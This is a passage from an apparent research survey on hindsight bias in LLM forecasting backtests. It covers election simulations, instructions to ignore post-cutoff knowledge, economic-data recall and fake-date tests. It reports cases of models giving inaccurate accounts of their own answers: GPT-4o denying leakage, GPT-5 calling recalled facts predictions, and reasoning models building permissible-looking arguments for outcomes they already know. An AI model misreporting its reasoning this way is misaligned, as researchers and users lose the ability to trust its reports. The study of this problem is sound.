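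The small number of close races is another limit. Eggers and colleagues count 353 House races within two points and 113 within half a point over 33 elections. At that rate, five elections would produce about 53 races within two points and 17 within half a point. Sarkar and Vafa's sample covers only a third of the seats contested, so it may contain fewer. With 17 races, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 20 points.

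Leakage probably explains part of the 70% to 80% figure, since the model's training text included most of the results and the chat version had revealed knowledge of the pandemic despite a similar instruction. But the election test does not prove leakage the way the appearance of "COVID-19" in a forecast from 2019 does.

### When the model knows the result but the simulated voters do not follow it

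Even on the most favorable reading of these figures, the model gets at least a fifth of the close races wrong. The gap between what a model has read and what it forecasts can be much wider, and it depends on how the researcher asks for the forecast.

Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, told a model to act as an impartial election predictor and asked it directly what percentage of the vote each candidate would win in each state. For 2020, its answers were within half a percentage point of the actual shares on average. For the 2024 election, held the day after they finished the paper, the same method gave Kamala Harris a 95% chance of victory, but Donald Trump won. The 95% was too confident because the method treats each state's result as independent of the others, but the contrast still suggests that the precision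 for 2020 came from memory.

Other researchers ask the model to play individual voters, then add up the votes. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such simulations from personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. The simplest personas contained only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. In richer versions, a language model added details such as income and occupation, then political views and leisure interests. In the richest, it wrote a free-form description of the person.

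For 2024, the census personas came closest to the real result. The more model-written text the personas contained, the further left the simulated electorate moved, and with the richest descriptions Democrats won every state. In the runs that Li and colleagues mapped, Llama 3.1 70B generated both the personas and their votes.

Li and colleagues then simulated the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results were presumably in the training data. They thought this might make the simulations more accurate, but the votes drifted left in the same way. The simulated electorate for 2016, when Trump won, still leaned much too far towards the Democrats.

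The predicted vote total can differ from the result the model learned in training because the model answers for one persona at a time, and nothing in the procedure compares the total with that result. The national result is also much less useful than a description of a particular data analyst in Manhattan for predicting how that analyst voted. Small leans can also add up to a landslide. If the model gives each of 1,000 voters in a state a 55% chance of voting Democratic and always picks the likelier option, the Democrat gets all 1,000 votes.

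A model can reproduce a recalled election result more easily if it gives probabilities for each voter's choice. If it assigned the national vote shares to every voter, the average would match the national result exactly, even if the model knew nothing about how different people vote. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, averaged models' probabilities for 3,880 Czech survey respondents and reproduced the 2021 parliamentary result with a low average error. The OpenAI models they used had training cutoffs at least two years after the election. The researchers also asked the models directly for the result, as a baseline for separating prior knowledge of the election from what the voter descriptions contributed.

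In these simulations, accuracy alone is weak evidence of whether a model remembered the result. The simulated voters in *FlockVote* (2025) got six of the seven swing states right for the 2024 election. The model behind them dated from April 2024, so it could not have read the result. In *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), simulated German voters missed the 2017 result, although it was probably in the models' training text. Simulating many voters also does not remove the political lean, which was still present among the roughly 330,000 simulated voters in *General Decision Models* (2026).

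### Five Korean elections

Kang (2026) ran a similar test on South Korea in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*. Each run used 5,000 simulated voters, with characteristics drawn from the census and political leanings from surveys. The model read a voter's profile and a description of the election, then chose a candidate. The table shows the results for Kang's main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

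| Election | Simulated vote | Actual vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2017 | Moon 71.3%, Hong 27.4%, Ahn 0.9% | Moon 41.1%, Hong 24.0%, Ahn 21.4% | Right |
| General, 2020 | Conservatives 46.4%, Democrats 45.5% | Conservatives 41.5%, Democrats 49.8% | Wrong |
| President, 2022 | Yoon 52.3%, Lee 47.6% | Yoon 48.6%, Lee 47.8% | Right |
| General, 2024 | Conservatives 50.0%, Democrats 47.0% | Conservatives 45.0%, Democrats 50.5% | Wrong |
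| President, 2025 | Lee 61.3%, Kim 38.7% | Lee 49.4%, Kim 41.2% | Right |

The model got all three presidential winners right and both general elections wrong. Kang attributes the difference to the simulated general elections, where voters chose between unnamed party candidates. When Kang reran the 2024 general election with the real candidates in 244 districts, the model correctly predicted a Democratic win, but by 124 seats to the conservatives' 118 rather than the actual 155 to 86.

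The split between election types is also specific to this one model. EXAONE, a Korean model from LG, got both general elections right and missed the 2025 presidential winner. Three correct winners are weak evidence in any case, since coin flips would get all three right one time in eight. With a stripped-down prompt that left out Kang's corrections for political bias, two models together picked seven of ten winners, as many as with the full system, but their average error in vote share was five times as large. They mostly predicted landslides for the progressive side, which happened to win most of these elections.

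Memory does not explain the pattern well either. Kang gives no training cutoffs, but Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so its training data cannot include the 2025 result. Yet the model predicted the 2025 winner correctly and the 2022 winner incorrectly.

The result that looks most like hindsight bias is Ahn Cheol-soo's 0.9% of the vote in the simulation of the 2017 election, in which he actually finished third with 21.4%. Kang first suggests that texts written after an election treat the winner as dominant and the other candidates as marginal. To check, Kang rewrote the description of the election to list Ahn first, give his policies as much detail as those of the two main candidates, and present a three-way race. Ahn's share rose to 18.8%, and Kang concludes that the description's wording had more effect than hindsight.

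The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a strong prompt can outweigh a bias that is still in the weights. Kang also chose the new wording after seeing how far the simulation had underestimated Ahn, so the correction relied partly on hindsight, even though every fact in it was public before the vote. The 2025 election fits the hindsight explanation poorly too. Hindsight should have lowered a losing candidate's share, but when Kang added that year's third candidate, Lee Jun-seok, three models gave him between 14% and 32%, well above the 8.3% he received.

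## Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a date

The easiest way to try to prevent hindsight bias is to tell the model in the prompt to use nothing it learned after the forecast date. If this worked, researchers could backtest even the newest models on years of settled questions. Sarkar and Vafa found an early reason to doubt it in their work with earnings calls, where "COVID-19" still appeared in 6.8% of the forecasts from 2019 despite this instruction.

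*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compares two conditions to measure how far the instruction falls short when models forecast real events. Under simulated ignorance, the model may have read the outcome, and the prompt tells it to disregard what it knows. Under true ignorance, the outcome came after the training cutoff, so the model cannot have read it. A model that could set its later knowledge aside should forecast about equally well in both conditions.

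### One instruction, two sets of questions

Li and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' official cutoffs fell between April 2024 and January 2025. One set of 201 questions resolved before the earliest cutoff, so every model could have read the answers, and another set of 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so none could have. The two sets add up to the 477 questions reported in the paper's abstract, but its description of the data says 470.

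Each model answered every question three times under each of four prompts. Two prompts asked for a probability straight away, and two asked for written reasoning first. One of each pair also told the model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date earlier than every resolution. The main measure uses the prompts with this instruction:

gap = average Brier score on the later questions − average Brier score on the earlier questions.

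Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive gap means the model did better on the questions whose answers it could have read. If the instruction worked and the two sets were equally hard, the gap would be close to zero.

A gap of zero would not prove that the model had recovered the contemporary probabilities, because a model that answered 50% to every question would score 0.25 on both sets.

### About half the advantage remains

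The instruction reduced the gap by 48%, but all nine models still did better on the earlier questions.

The effect varied greatly by subject. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. These figures imply gaps of roughly 0.11 and 0.17 without the instruction, so the models had a sizeable advantage on business questions too. Li and colleagues suggest that models store the outcomes of elections and wars more deeply because these events get so much coverage. That is plausible, but the later political questions may also have been harder than the earlier ones, and they checked difficulty only for all subjects together.

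Asking for written reasoning did not solve the problem. Without the instruction, it made forecasts worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones. Li and colleagues think that a model answering directly can retrieve a stored outcome, and that writing out an argument interrupts the retrieval. With the instruction, written reasoning changed little.

The three reasoning models had larger gaps than the other six. Developers train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, so that they work through a problem at length before responding.

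| Models | Gap with direct answers | Gap with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Li and colleagues argue that this training rewards both a correct answer and an acceptable explanation, so the model learns to build a permissible argument for an answer it already has. They did not train any models to check this. Model size is another possible cause, because larger models memorise more and the group of six includes a model with only 20 billion parameters. The grouping is also questionable because it counts OpenAI's two gpt-oss models as non-reasoning models, although OpenAI trained them to reason.

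### Were the later questions simply harder?

If the later questions were harder, a gap would appear even without leakage. There is reason to expect they were, because a model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would be forecasting from the start of 2023, about a year before an event in early 2024 and more than two years before one in mid-2025.

Li and colleagues compared the difficulty of the two question sets using the forecasts Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. These users scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Because they had that week's news, their similar scores show that the sets were about equally hard for someone with current information, but not necessarily for someone whose information stopped in January 2023.

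Alongside these human scores, the paper gives average model scores of 0.11 and 0.24, a gap of 0.13, and labels the model scores as results with the instruction. They look more like results without it. The gaps in the table above average about 0.07 across the nine models, which is roughly half of 0.13, as expected if 52% of the gap remains with the instruction.

A better check compares two models with different training cutoffs on the same questions. For questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, the outcomes could have been in the training data of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not of GPT-5.1, which has a September cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). Because the questions were identical, neither their difficulty nor their distance from January 2023 can explain the difference. General skill is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5.1 did slightly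 better (0.21 against 0.23) on questions that resolved after both cutoffs.

DeepSeek-V3.2's training text also covered the weeks of news leading up to the outcomes, which GPT-5.1's did not, so the comparison does not show that DeepSeek-V3.2 recalled the outcomes themselves. Zhang and Stadie warn about this recency advantage. In the four models where they found it, it was 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points, almost as much as some of the gaps here.

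The distinction matters a great deal for estimating how much of a backtest score comes from remembered outcomes. It matters less for judging the instruction, which ruled out everything after 1 January 2023, including the news of autumn 2024, so an advantage from either source means the instruction failed.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. The comparison covers only two models, and the paper doesn't report a margin of error or the number of late-2024 questions. These questions are outside the two main sets, and the paper gives DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

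The quarterly scores provide some further evidence of leakage. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. Harder questions should have hurt both models at the same time, and a recency advantage should fade gradually. Leakage better explains abrupt losses at two different dates, though quarterly averages are too coarse to date a jump precisely.

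### Why clean reasoning can still carry the outcome

A model's written reasoning may not reveal leakage. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning on the earlier questions for facts that nobody could have known by 1 January 2023. With the instruction in place, 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers passed, compared with 98.2% of the other models' answers. The reasoning models also did better on a check for logical consistency, 99.4% to 96.7%. Human annotators agreed with 94% of GPT-4o's verdicts in a sample of 36. The reasoning models had the larger gaps even though they did better on both checks.

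This is possible because the same weights store the outcome and produce the argument. A forecast requires many judgment calls, such as which past cases to compare, how much each fact should count and what number to state. Knowledge of the outcome can influence each one without appearing in the text.

One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that lasting ceasefires within a year are relatively rare and suggested 10% to 20% as a rough starting point. Its final answer was 4%, and there was no ceasefire. A careful forecaster in January 2023 could also have started at 15% and ended at 4%, so this answer alone doesn't prove that hindsight influenced the forecast. That influence can be detected only when a model is right too often across many questions.

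*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about reasoning that mentions no future facts. The paper describes a forecasting system, and its tests use only models whose training cutoffs precede the questions. Checking the date of each claim in an argument has the same limit, because a model can cite only old facts and still weigh them in a way that reflects the outcome.

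Two of Li and colleagues' other examples are less convincing. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified. Those votes took place in 2023, so the answer openly broke the instruction, and a competent audit would catch it. The paper also presents a forecast of a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025 as a case of true ignorance, although the model that made it has an official cutoff of January 2025. In its argument, the model cited a report from 25 November 2024, almost two years after its knowledge was supposed to stop.

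### Asking for facts the model should not have

The gap measure detects leakage in a set of forecasts but does not show which answers the leakage affected. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the EACL conference on computational linguistics, counted individual leaks. The study, whose title means "before the event", tested whether models can answer using only what was known before a given date.

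The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro four tasks. For share prices and event dates, they first asked for each fact without any restriction and counted leaks only for facts the model could recall. The table gives the lowest and highest leakage rates among the three models.

| Task | What counted as a leak | Basic prompt | Told to use nothing later | Asked to check its answer |
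|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a share price a year ahead | Within 3% of the real price | 36–87% | 6–44% | 5–26% |
| Date an unforeseeable event a week ahead | The exact date | 60–97% | 27–98% | 3–34% |
| List five facts about a Wikipedia topic | Any later fact | 13–20% | 10–21% | 13–23% |
| List notable papers from part of a year | Any later paper | 66–82% | 77–86% | 39–81% |

They also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and giving a worked example. No prompt prevented leakage across all the tasks.

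The instruction worked best on share prices, where GPT-4o's leakage rate fell from 87% to 7%. Part of that drop came from absurd predictions, which count as free of leakage but are useless as forecasts. The average gap between GPT-4o's predictions and those of human analysts rose from $72 to $491, more than most of the shares cost.

For questions about event dates, the right answer was "I don't know". GPT-4o was told that it was 11 January 2012 but still gave 13 January as the day the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground. Leaks were more common when the event was close to the pretended date. With the instruction, GPT-4o leaked 38% of dates for events one week after the pretended date, 9.5% for events one month after and 3.5% for events a year after. The instruction had little effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which leaked 98%, 94% and 72% over the same intervals.

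The leak rates for scientific papers overstate how often the models listed late papers, because a list of five or six counted as a leak if even one paper was late. With the instruction, about 34% of the individual papers were late. If each of five papers had a 34% chance of being late, about 87% of lists (1 − 0.66⁵) would contain at least one. Liu and colleagues put the natural baseline at 50%, since the cutoffs fell around the middle of the year that the prompt asked about, so the models avoided some later papers, but far from all.

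Asking a model to check its own answer gave the lowest leakage rates in many cases, but this works only if the model detects its mistake. GPT-4o listed the October 2018 paper on BERT, an influential language model, despite a supposed knowledge cutoff of 1 July 2018. When asked whether it had used later information, it answered that there was no leakage.

### Forgetting an event but keeping its consequences

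These instructions work better when the question is about a fact the model was told to ignore than when it is about something that fact caused. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed this. In one of its questions, the model must say which year Tokyo would host the Olympics, as if its knowledge ended in 2018. The right answer is 2020, as planned, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games to 2021.

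Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, prompts setting an earlier cutoff succeeded on about 82.5% of direct factual questions, 70% of questions about words whose meaning had changed, and only 19.2% of questions like the Olympic one. This is a bad sign for forecasting, where a model is more likely to be influenced by the effects of later events than to be asked about those events by name.

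Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 50%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3. The apparent conflict with Li and colleagues arises because the tests measure different things. A model can work out that the Olympics come every four years and answer 2020 while still knowing what happened. No such rule gives the probability of a ceasefire, so the model has to make a judgment, which its knowledge of what happened can influence.

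A better prompt helps somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate their supposed cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years. On a filtered version of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. The usual request to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the model brought up later events as it reasoned.

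Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had happened, with the cutoff set at or before the year of each event, so the correct answer was always "no". The new prompt raised the success rate from 72% to 89.5%. But the model can pass this test by recalling the year of a battle, comparing it with the cutoff and answering "no", which uses knowledge it is supposed to lack. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* reports similar behavior in GPT-5. Stating a past date reduced how often the model claimed to know economic facts from 39% to 1% but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

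Training could go further than prompting. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) trains two Qwen2.5 models to judge whether a response respects a cutoff, in order to steer their own answers away from later information. This makes sense for factual answers that reveal a later event, but it is less likely to help when a model gives a probability of 4% and cites only old facts, because the response doesn't show whether later knowledge influenced the number.

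### Models released in 2026

Almost all of these tests used models released before 2026. An exception is Qwen3.5-9B, a small model tested in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. Stating a past date cut its claims to know the facts from 63% to 53%. This did not lower its accuracy, but its accuracy was already close to chance.

Other evidence suggests that stating a date can itself bring out hindsight. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data as first published, some with their dates and some without, and asked them to predict the direction of markets. Jia then measured how much more often each model predicted a fall in 11 crisis months, such as those of late 2008, than in 36 calm ones.

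Adding the date widened this difference in all six 2026-generation models, by 19 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B. Jia could measure the effect in only three of the 2024 models, and none of them showed a clear increase.

Jia also shifted the dates on the data by five and a half years. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions largely followed these false dates. The difference between crisis and calm months was 45 points larger when Jia sorted the model's answers by the false date than by the true one. A prompt that begins "assume it is October 2008" may therefore lead the model to use what it learned about the crash, even though the prompt is meant to prevent this.

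Part of this effect may be legitimate. By February 2009 the financial crisis was public knowledge, so a forecaster told the date would have good reason to be more pessimistic. The comparison does not separate what people already knew in a given month from what they learned later.

Zhang and Stadie tested newer models without telling them to ignore later knowledge. They compared GPT-5.5's scores with those of forecasts that older OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage shrank by 0.078 Brier points at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage. They found no significant change for GPT-5.4, but their test could have missed a small one.

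*WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, excludes any question that opened before the tested model's cutoff. The paper reports that, without this filter, scores based on a model's knowledge alone can substantially overstate its forecasting ability, most clearly for GPT-5.4. Zhang and Stadie's result for the same model is a reason for caution, since some of its advantage could come from recent background knowledge rather than knowledge of the outcomes. The filter removes both advantages, but it also removes most of the questions on which a new model could be tested.

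## Past growth, inflation and interest rates

Economic statistics allow a clear test for hindsight. The US unemployment rate for any month has an official value and a known release date, so a researcher can establish what forecasters knew on a given day. Agencies revise many statistics for years, but archives preserve the figures as first published, so researchers can check whether a model used a revised figure in a forecast dated before the revision. A model that did so used later information.

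### How accurately Claude recalled old figures

In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly US statistics going back to the 1940s. The model had no web access but could use everything it had learned up to its April 2024 cutoff. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points, a measure of typical error that gives more weight to large misses.

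| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

Claude's figures for recent unemployment and inflation were almost exact. Its figures for GDP growth followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings. Errors were larger for early decades. This may reflect a shortage of old text, but the economy was also more volatile then, which makes any rough estimate less accurate.

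Accuracy also fell as the cutoff approached. For most of the statistics, the error roughly doubled in the year before April 2024, though the samples are small. Crane and colleagues suggest that the training text contains little about recent months. News reports mention a figure on the day of its release, while books and academic papers discuss it months or years later.

### Hindsight without a recalled fact

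A government's first estimate of GDP growth rests on incomplete data, and the revised figure can differ noticeably. Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the first estimate of each quarter and, separately, for the fully revised figure. They then looked for the mixture of the two published numbers that best matched each set of answers from 1980 to 2019:

model's answer ≈ *w* × first estimate + (1 − *w*) × revised figure.

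When the model was asked for the revised figure, the weight on the first estimate, *w*, was 0.41. When it was asked for the first estimate, *w* was 0.66, so the revised figure still had about a third of the weight. For example, if the government first reported growth of 2% and later revised it to 3%, the model would tend to answer about 2.3% when asked for the first estimate. Individual answers often differ from the weighted average by more than a percentage point.

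No agency ever published that 2.3%, so a search of the model's answer for leaked facts would find nothing. But the extra 0.3 points come from data nobody had on the day of the first estimate, so a forecast that starts from 2.3% already includes part of the revision.

A model may also blend neighbouring quarters. If it remembers growth as a smooth curve, its figure for the quarter before a crash will be too low, because the curve is already falling towards the crash. To test for this, Crane and colleagues told Claude not to use data from after the quarter it was estimating. They then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, the difference between actual growth and the forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. If the poll used the available information well, nobody could have known the surprise in advance.

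When growth beat the poll by one point, the estimate for the preceding quarter was 0.16 points higher for 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, and 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989. The pattern appears only after the researchers account for the poll's forecast and for actual growth in that quarter and the two before it, and it disappears when they include 2020. They call the evidence preliminary.

### Mistaking which figures were already out

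A forecaster also has to know which statistics are available. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, Crane and colleagues told Claude that it was 5 p.m. on that day and asked for the latest month covered by each of 13 economic indicators. They counted an indicator as leaked on a given day if more than half of Claude's ten answers named a month whose figure was not yet out.

Leaks were rare for any single indicator. Consumer prices, the worst case, leaked on fewer than 7% of days. But the errors fell on different days for different indicators, so at least one of the 13 leaked on 20.2% of days. Some of these mistakes are understandable. In early January 2015, for example, Claude answered that the December jobs report was out. The report usually appears on the first Friday of the month, but that month it came out on the 9th.

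Claude also made the opposite mistake and cited old figures when newer ones were available. When the researchers told it to name a new release if it was at least 51% sure, stale answers became less common but leaks became more common. Overall accuracy improved for construction spending and got worse for consumer prices.

These errors help explain why Claude did not forecast far better than the professional poll, as a model with full access to the answers should have. Told to forecast one quarter ahead from past dates, it did about as well as the poll and often somewhat better. Crane and colleagues suggest that its memory is too imprecise to reproduce the outcome or to keep later data out. If so, a believable backtest score is not evidence that the forecasts are free of leakage.

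### Telling GPT-4o that it was 2010

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found much more accurate recall in GPT-4o, which has an October 2023 cutoff. For dates before the cutoff, its average error was 0.15 points for GDP growth and 0.03 points for unemployment. For later dates, the errors rose to 0.95 and 0.26.

They then asked the model for GDP growth from 1990 to 2023 and told it to use no information from after 2010. They put this instruction in the system message (standing instructions that precede a conversation), in the user's message with the question, or in both. The percentages measure how often the model's figure fell on the correct side of 2.5% growth.

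| Where the limit appeared | Correct, up to 2010 | Correct, after 2010 | Answers after 2010 | Refusals after 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50 | 1 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 18 | 32 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 13 | 38 |

Lopez-Lira and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the 98.0% accuracy in the first row and the 40% accuracy after the model's real cutoff. The average error is better evidence than this contrast, because the 40% comes from just six quarters, and in all six the model was right about whether growth would rise or fall. With the limit in the system message, GPT-4o's estimates of growth after 2010 were off by only 0.05 points on average, which is far too precise for a forecast.

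The other two rows show that the instruction's placement matters. When the limit was in the user's message, the model refused most questions about later years, and its average error on the rest rose to about 0.6 points.

A test on share prices has many more observations. The researchers asked the model for the daily level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1990 to 2008, and told it to use nothing from after 1999. Its average error was 1.39% for dates through 1999 and 0.67% for later dates. If it had followed the instruction, it would have done worse on the later dates.

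### Why a weaker answer proves nothing

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from the answers whether the instruction worked, even though the refusals and larger errors may look like a partial success.

The researcher wants to know what a model would have forecast if its training had stopped in 2010. No such version exists, so the researcher has to rely on the fully trained model's answers. Suppose the question is whether growth would exceed 2.5% in some later year, and in fact it did not. If the model answers "no", it may have forecast well or recalled the result. If it answers "yes", it may have made a forecasting error, or it may have learned the result in training and still answered as a typical forecaster would have in 2010, perhaps by drawing on what forecasters wrote at the time.

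Both answers are therefore compatible with either forecast from the missing model. Economists call such a quantity unidentified, meaning the data cannot determine it without further assumptions. Asking more questions does not help, because each new answer has the same two explanations.

The argument also applies to models that developers have trained to forget. An outside observer cannot distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that has learned not to output it.

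A short test on events after the training cutoff is also not enough to rule out hindsight bias, even if accuracy looks similar. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in a backtest but its true accuracy is 60%. Its score on 17 months of later data would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so a researcher could easily miss the 20-point drop.

The argument does not cover tasks whose correct answer is unaffected by later events, such as finding the company names in a report. It does cover judging the tone of a 2007 article about housing, because someone who knows about the 2008 crash may find it more worrying. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also include listing a company's risks, since knowing which risks materialised affects which ones seem important.

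Scores can show that an instruction failed but not that it worked. An average error of 0.05 points over 50 quarters shows failure, because forecasting without hindsight could not be that accurate. The result also holds only if researchers assume nothing about how leakage behaves, and a credible extra assumption can make progress possible.

### Moving the same economy to 2030

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), economists at the Bank of Russia, make one such assumption in *Fake Date Tests*. They give a model the same economic figures under two different dates.

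One example prompt gives a US interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and asks for the interest rate a year later. One version is dated 15 May 2005, when these were the real figures, and the other is dated 15 February 2030. Both tell the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the figures in the prompt. A model that obeys has no other information about either year, so its two forecasts should be the same. If they differ, the date has probably led the model to use knowledge that the instruction ruled out.

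The three-year gap between the limit and the real date separates lookahead bias from what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias, which is close to the recency advantage that Zhang and Stadie describe. For a date within its training period, a model has rich background knowledge, such as policy debates and news about the banks, that it will lack when it forecasts the real future.

A second test moves the limit forward to 15 May 2005, so the model may use everything known on the forecast date. A difference in this test points to context bias only if the model passed the first test. Otherwise, the difference could also come from the problem that the first test detects.

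They tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 dates from May 2005 to February 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of each prompt. All three models failed both tests for interest rates, inflation and growth. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. Given these figures with their real date, the models mostly treated them as the start of a recession. When the date was changed to 2030, they put more weight on the risk of inflation and gave higher forecasts for all three statistics. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its pessimistic forecasts by arguing that the low interest rate pointed to a weak economy. This argument is reasonable, and looks suspicious only in comparison with the 2030 forecasts.

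However, failing the first test mainly shows that a model broke the instruction. It does not show that the model knew the outcome, because much of the information the models used was public at the time. Under the 2008 date, Kimi-K2 often mentioned earlier interest rate cuts and stress in the financial system, which the instruction ruled out but any forecaster in November 2008 knew about. When the researchers read samples of the answers for that date and for May 2021, they found only a few direct references to events after the forecast date.

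The second test produced a clearer case. In a forecast dated 15 August 2008, Qwen3 predicted that inflation would fall because of "the sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009". On that date, oil had only just begun to fall from its July peak.

The method assumes that a model that follows the limit would respond the same way to any date well beyond it. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this with a limit of August 2025 and forecast dates running to 2035, all later than the models' training data. The forecasts changed somewhat with the date, but usually much less than between the real and fake dates. Some Qwen3 forecasts also varied with the season, and for the February 2025 figures its sensitivity to the date was as large as the effect being tested. Matching forecasts under the real and fake dates would not have shown that a model followed the limit, since it could have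 used later knowledge under both.

Leaving out the date may reduce hindsight bias if the date triggers it. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) gave GPT-4o economic releases without dates, and the model guessed the year correctly only 5.6% of the time.

### Facts the model said it did not know

A researcher could also ask a model which outcomes it knows and remove those from the backtest. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tests this idea with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts cover monthly economic statistics, the share prices of 50 large companies and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions.

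Many of these facts are easy to guess. A model could repeat last month's figure, or always answer that the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged, which was true in 78% of months. The main score therefore excludes numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating last month's value, and gives rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. After these adjustments, guessing scores about 27%.

GPT-5 claimed to know only about half of what it could answer. It was less accurate about facts it said it did not know, getting 61% right compared with 95% of those it claimed to know, but 61% is still more than twice the score from guessing.

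The 61% also understates the problem, because it includes recent facts that GPT-5 could not have read. GPT-5's accuracy dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. Among the facts it said it did not know, it got 75% right before that point and 33% afterwards. Removing the facts that GPT-5 claimed to know would also discard about half of the questions from before the drop.

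The benchmark also includes a simulated backtest, in which the prompt gives a past date and asks the model to predict the following month's figure. GPT-5 almost never claimed to know the outcome when given the date, but its accuracy did not change. In one case, the prompt set the date to 31 December 2020 and asked for Intel's share price at the end of January. GPT-5 replied that it did not know the outcome and picked $55.51 from the options, which was correct.

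GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers about the period covered by its training data as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. Its accuracy on later facts was 39%. A researcher who trusted the labels would think GPT-5 more than twice as accurate as it was on outcomes outside its training data. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which scored 44% within the period covered by its training data and 33% on later facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 reacted differently to the date, and its claims of knowledge rose from 37% to 46%.

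Even the developer's stated cutoff can be misleading. Meta gives December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B, but the model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, though its answers still claimed knowledge of facts until early 2023. This error was a safe one, because a cutoff stated too late does not expose tests on later events to hindsight.

The questions are multiple choice, so a model may recognise a figure it could not have produced without seeing the options. It may also get some right by extending a trend, since the adjustments remove only the simplest kind of guess. Neither possibility explains why GPT-5's accuracy falls so far at its cutoff.

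### Subtracting the leak from a forecast of 2021 inflation

In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) studies the US inflation surge of 2021, accepting that leakage is present and trying to cancel it out. Monthly inflation, expressed as a yearly rate, averaged 6.93% that year. In January, economists in the Blue Chip survey had predicted 2.0%.

Stevanović wanted to know whether economists who remembered the high inflation of the 1970s would have predicted higher inflation. Stevanović prompted Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o to forecast as either an experienced economist, who had worked since the early 1970s, or a young one, who had started in the mid-2000s and seen mostly low inflation. A neutral prompt gave no career history. Each prompt included the data available in January, April, July or October 2021. Each model ran every combination of prompt and date five times, producing 120 forecasts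 in total.

Both models had read about the surge, so neither character's forecast can be taken at face value. Let *μ* be the forecast that a character would give without leakage, and let *λ* be the amount that leakage adds. The difference between the observed forecasts is then

(*μ*ₑ + *λ*ₑ) − (*μ*ᵧ + *λ*ᵧ) = (*μ*ₑ − *μ*ᵧ) + (*λ*ₑ − *λ*ᵧ),

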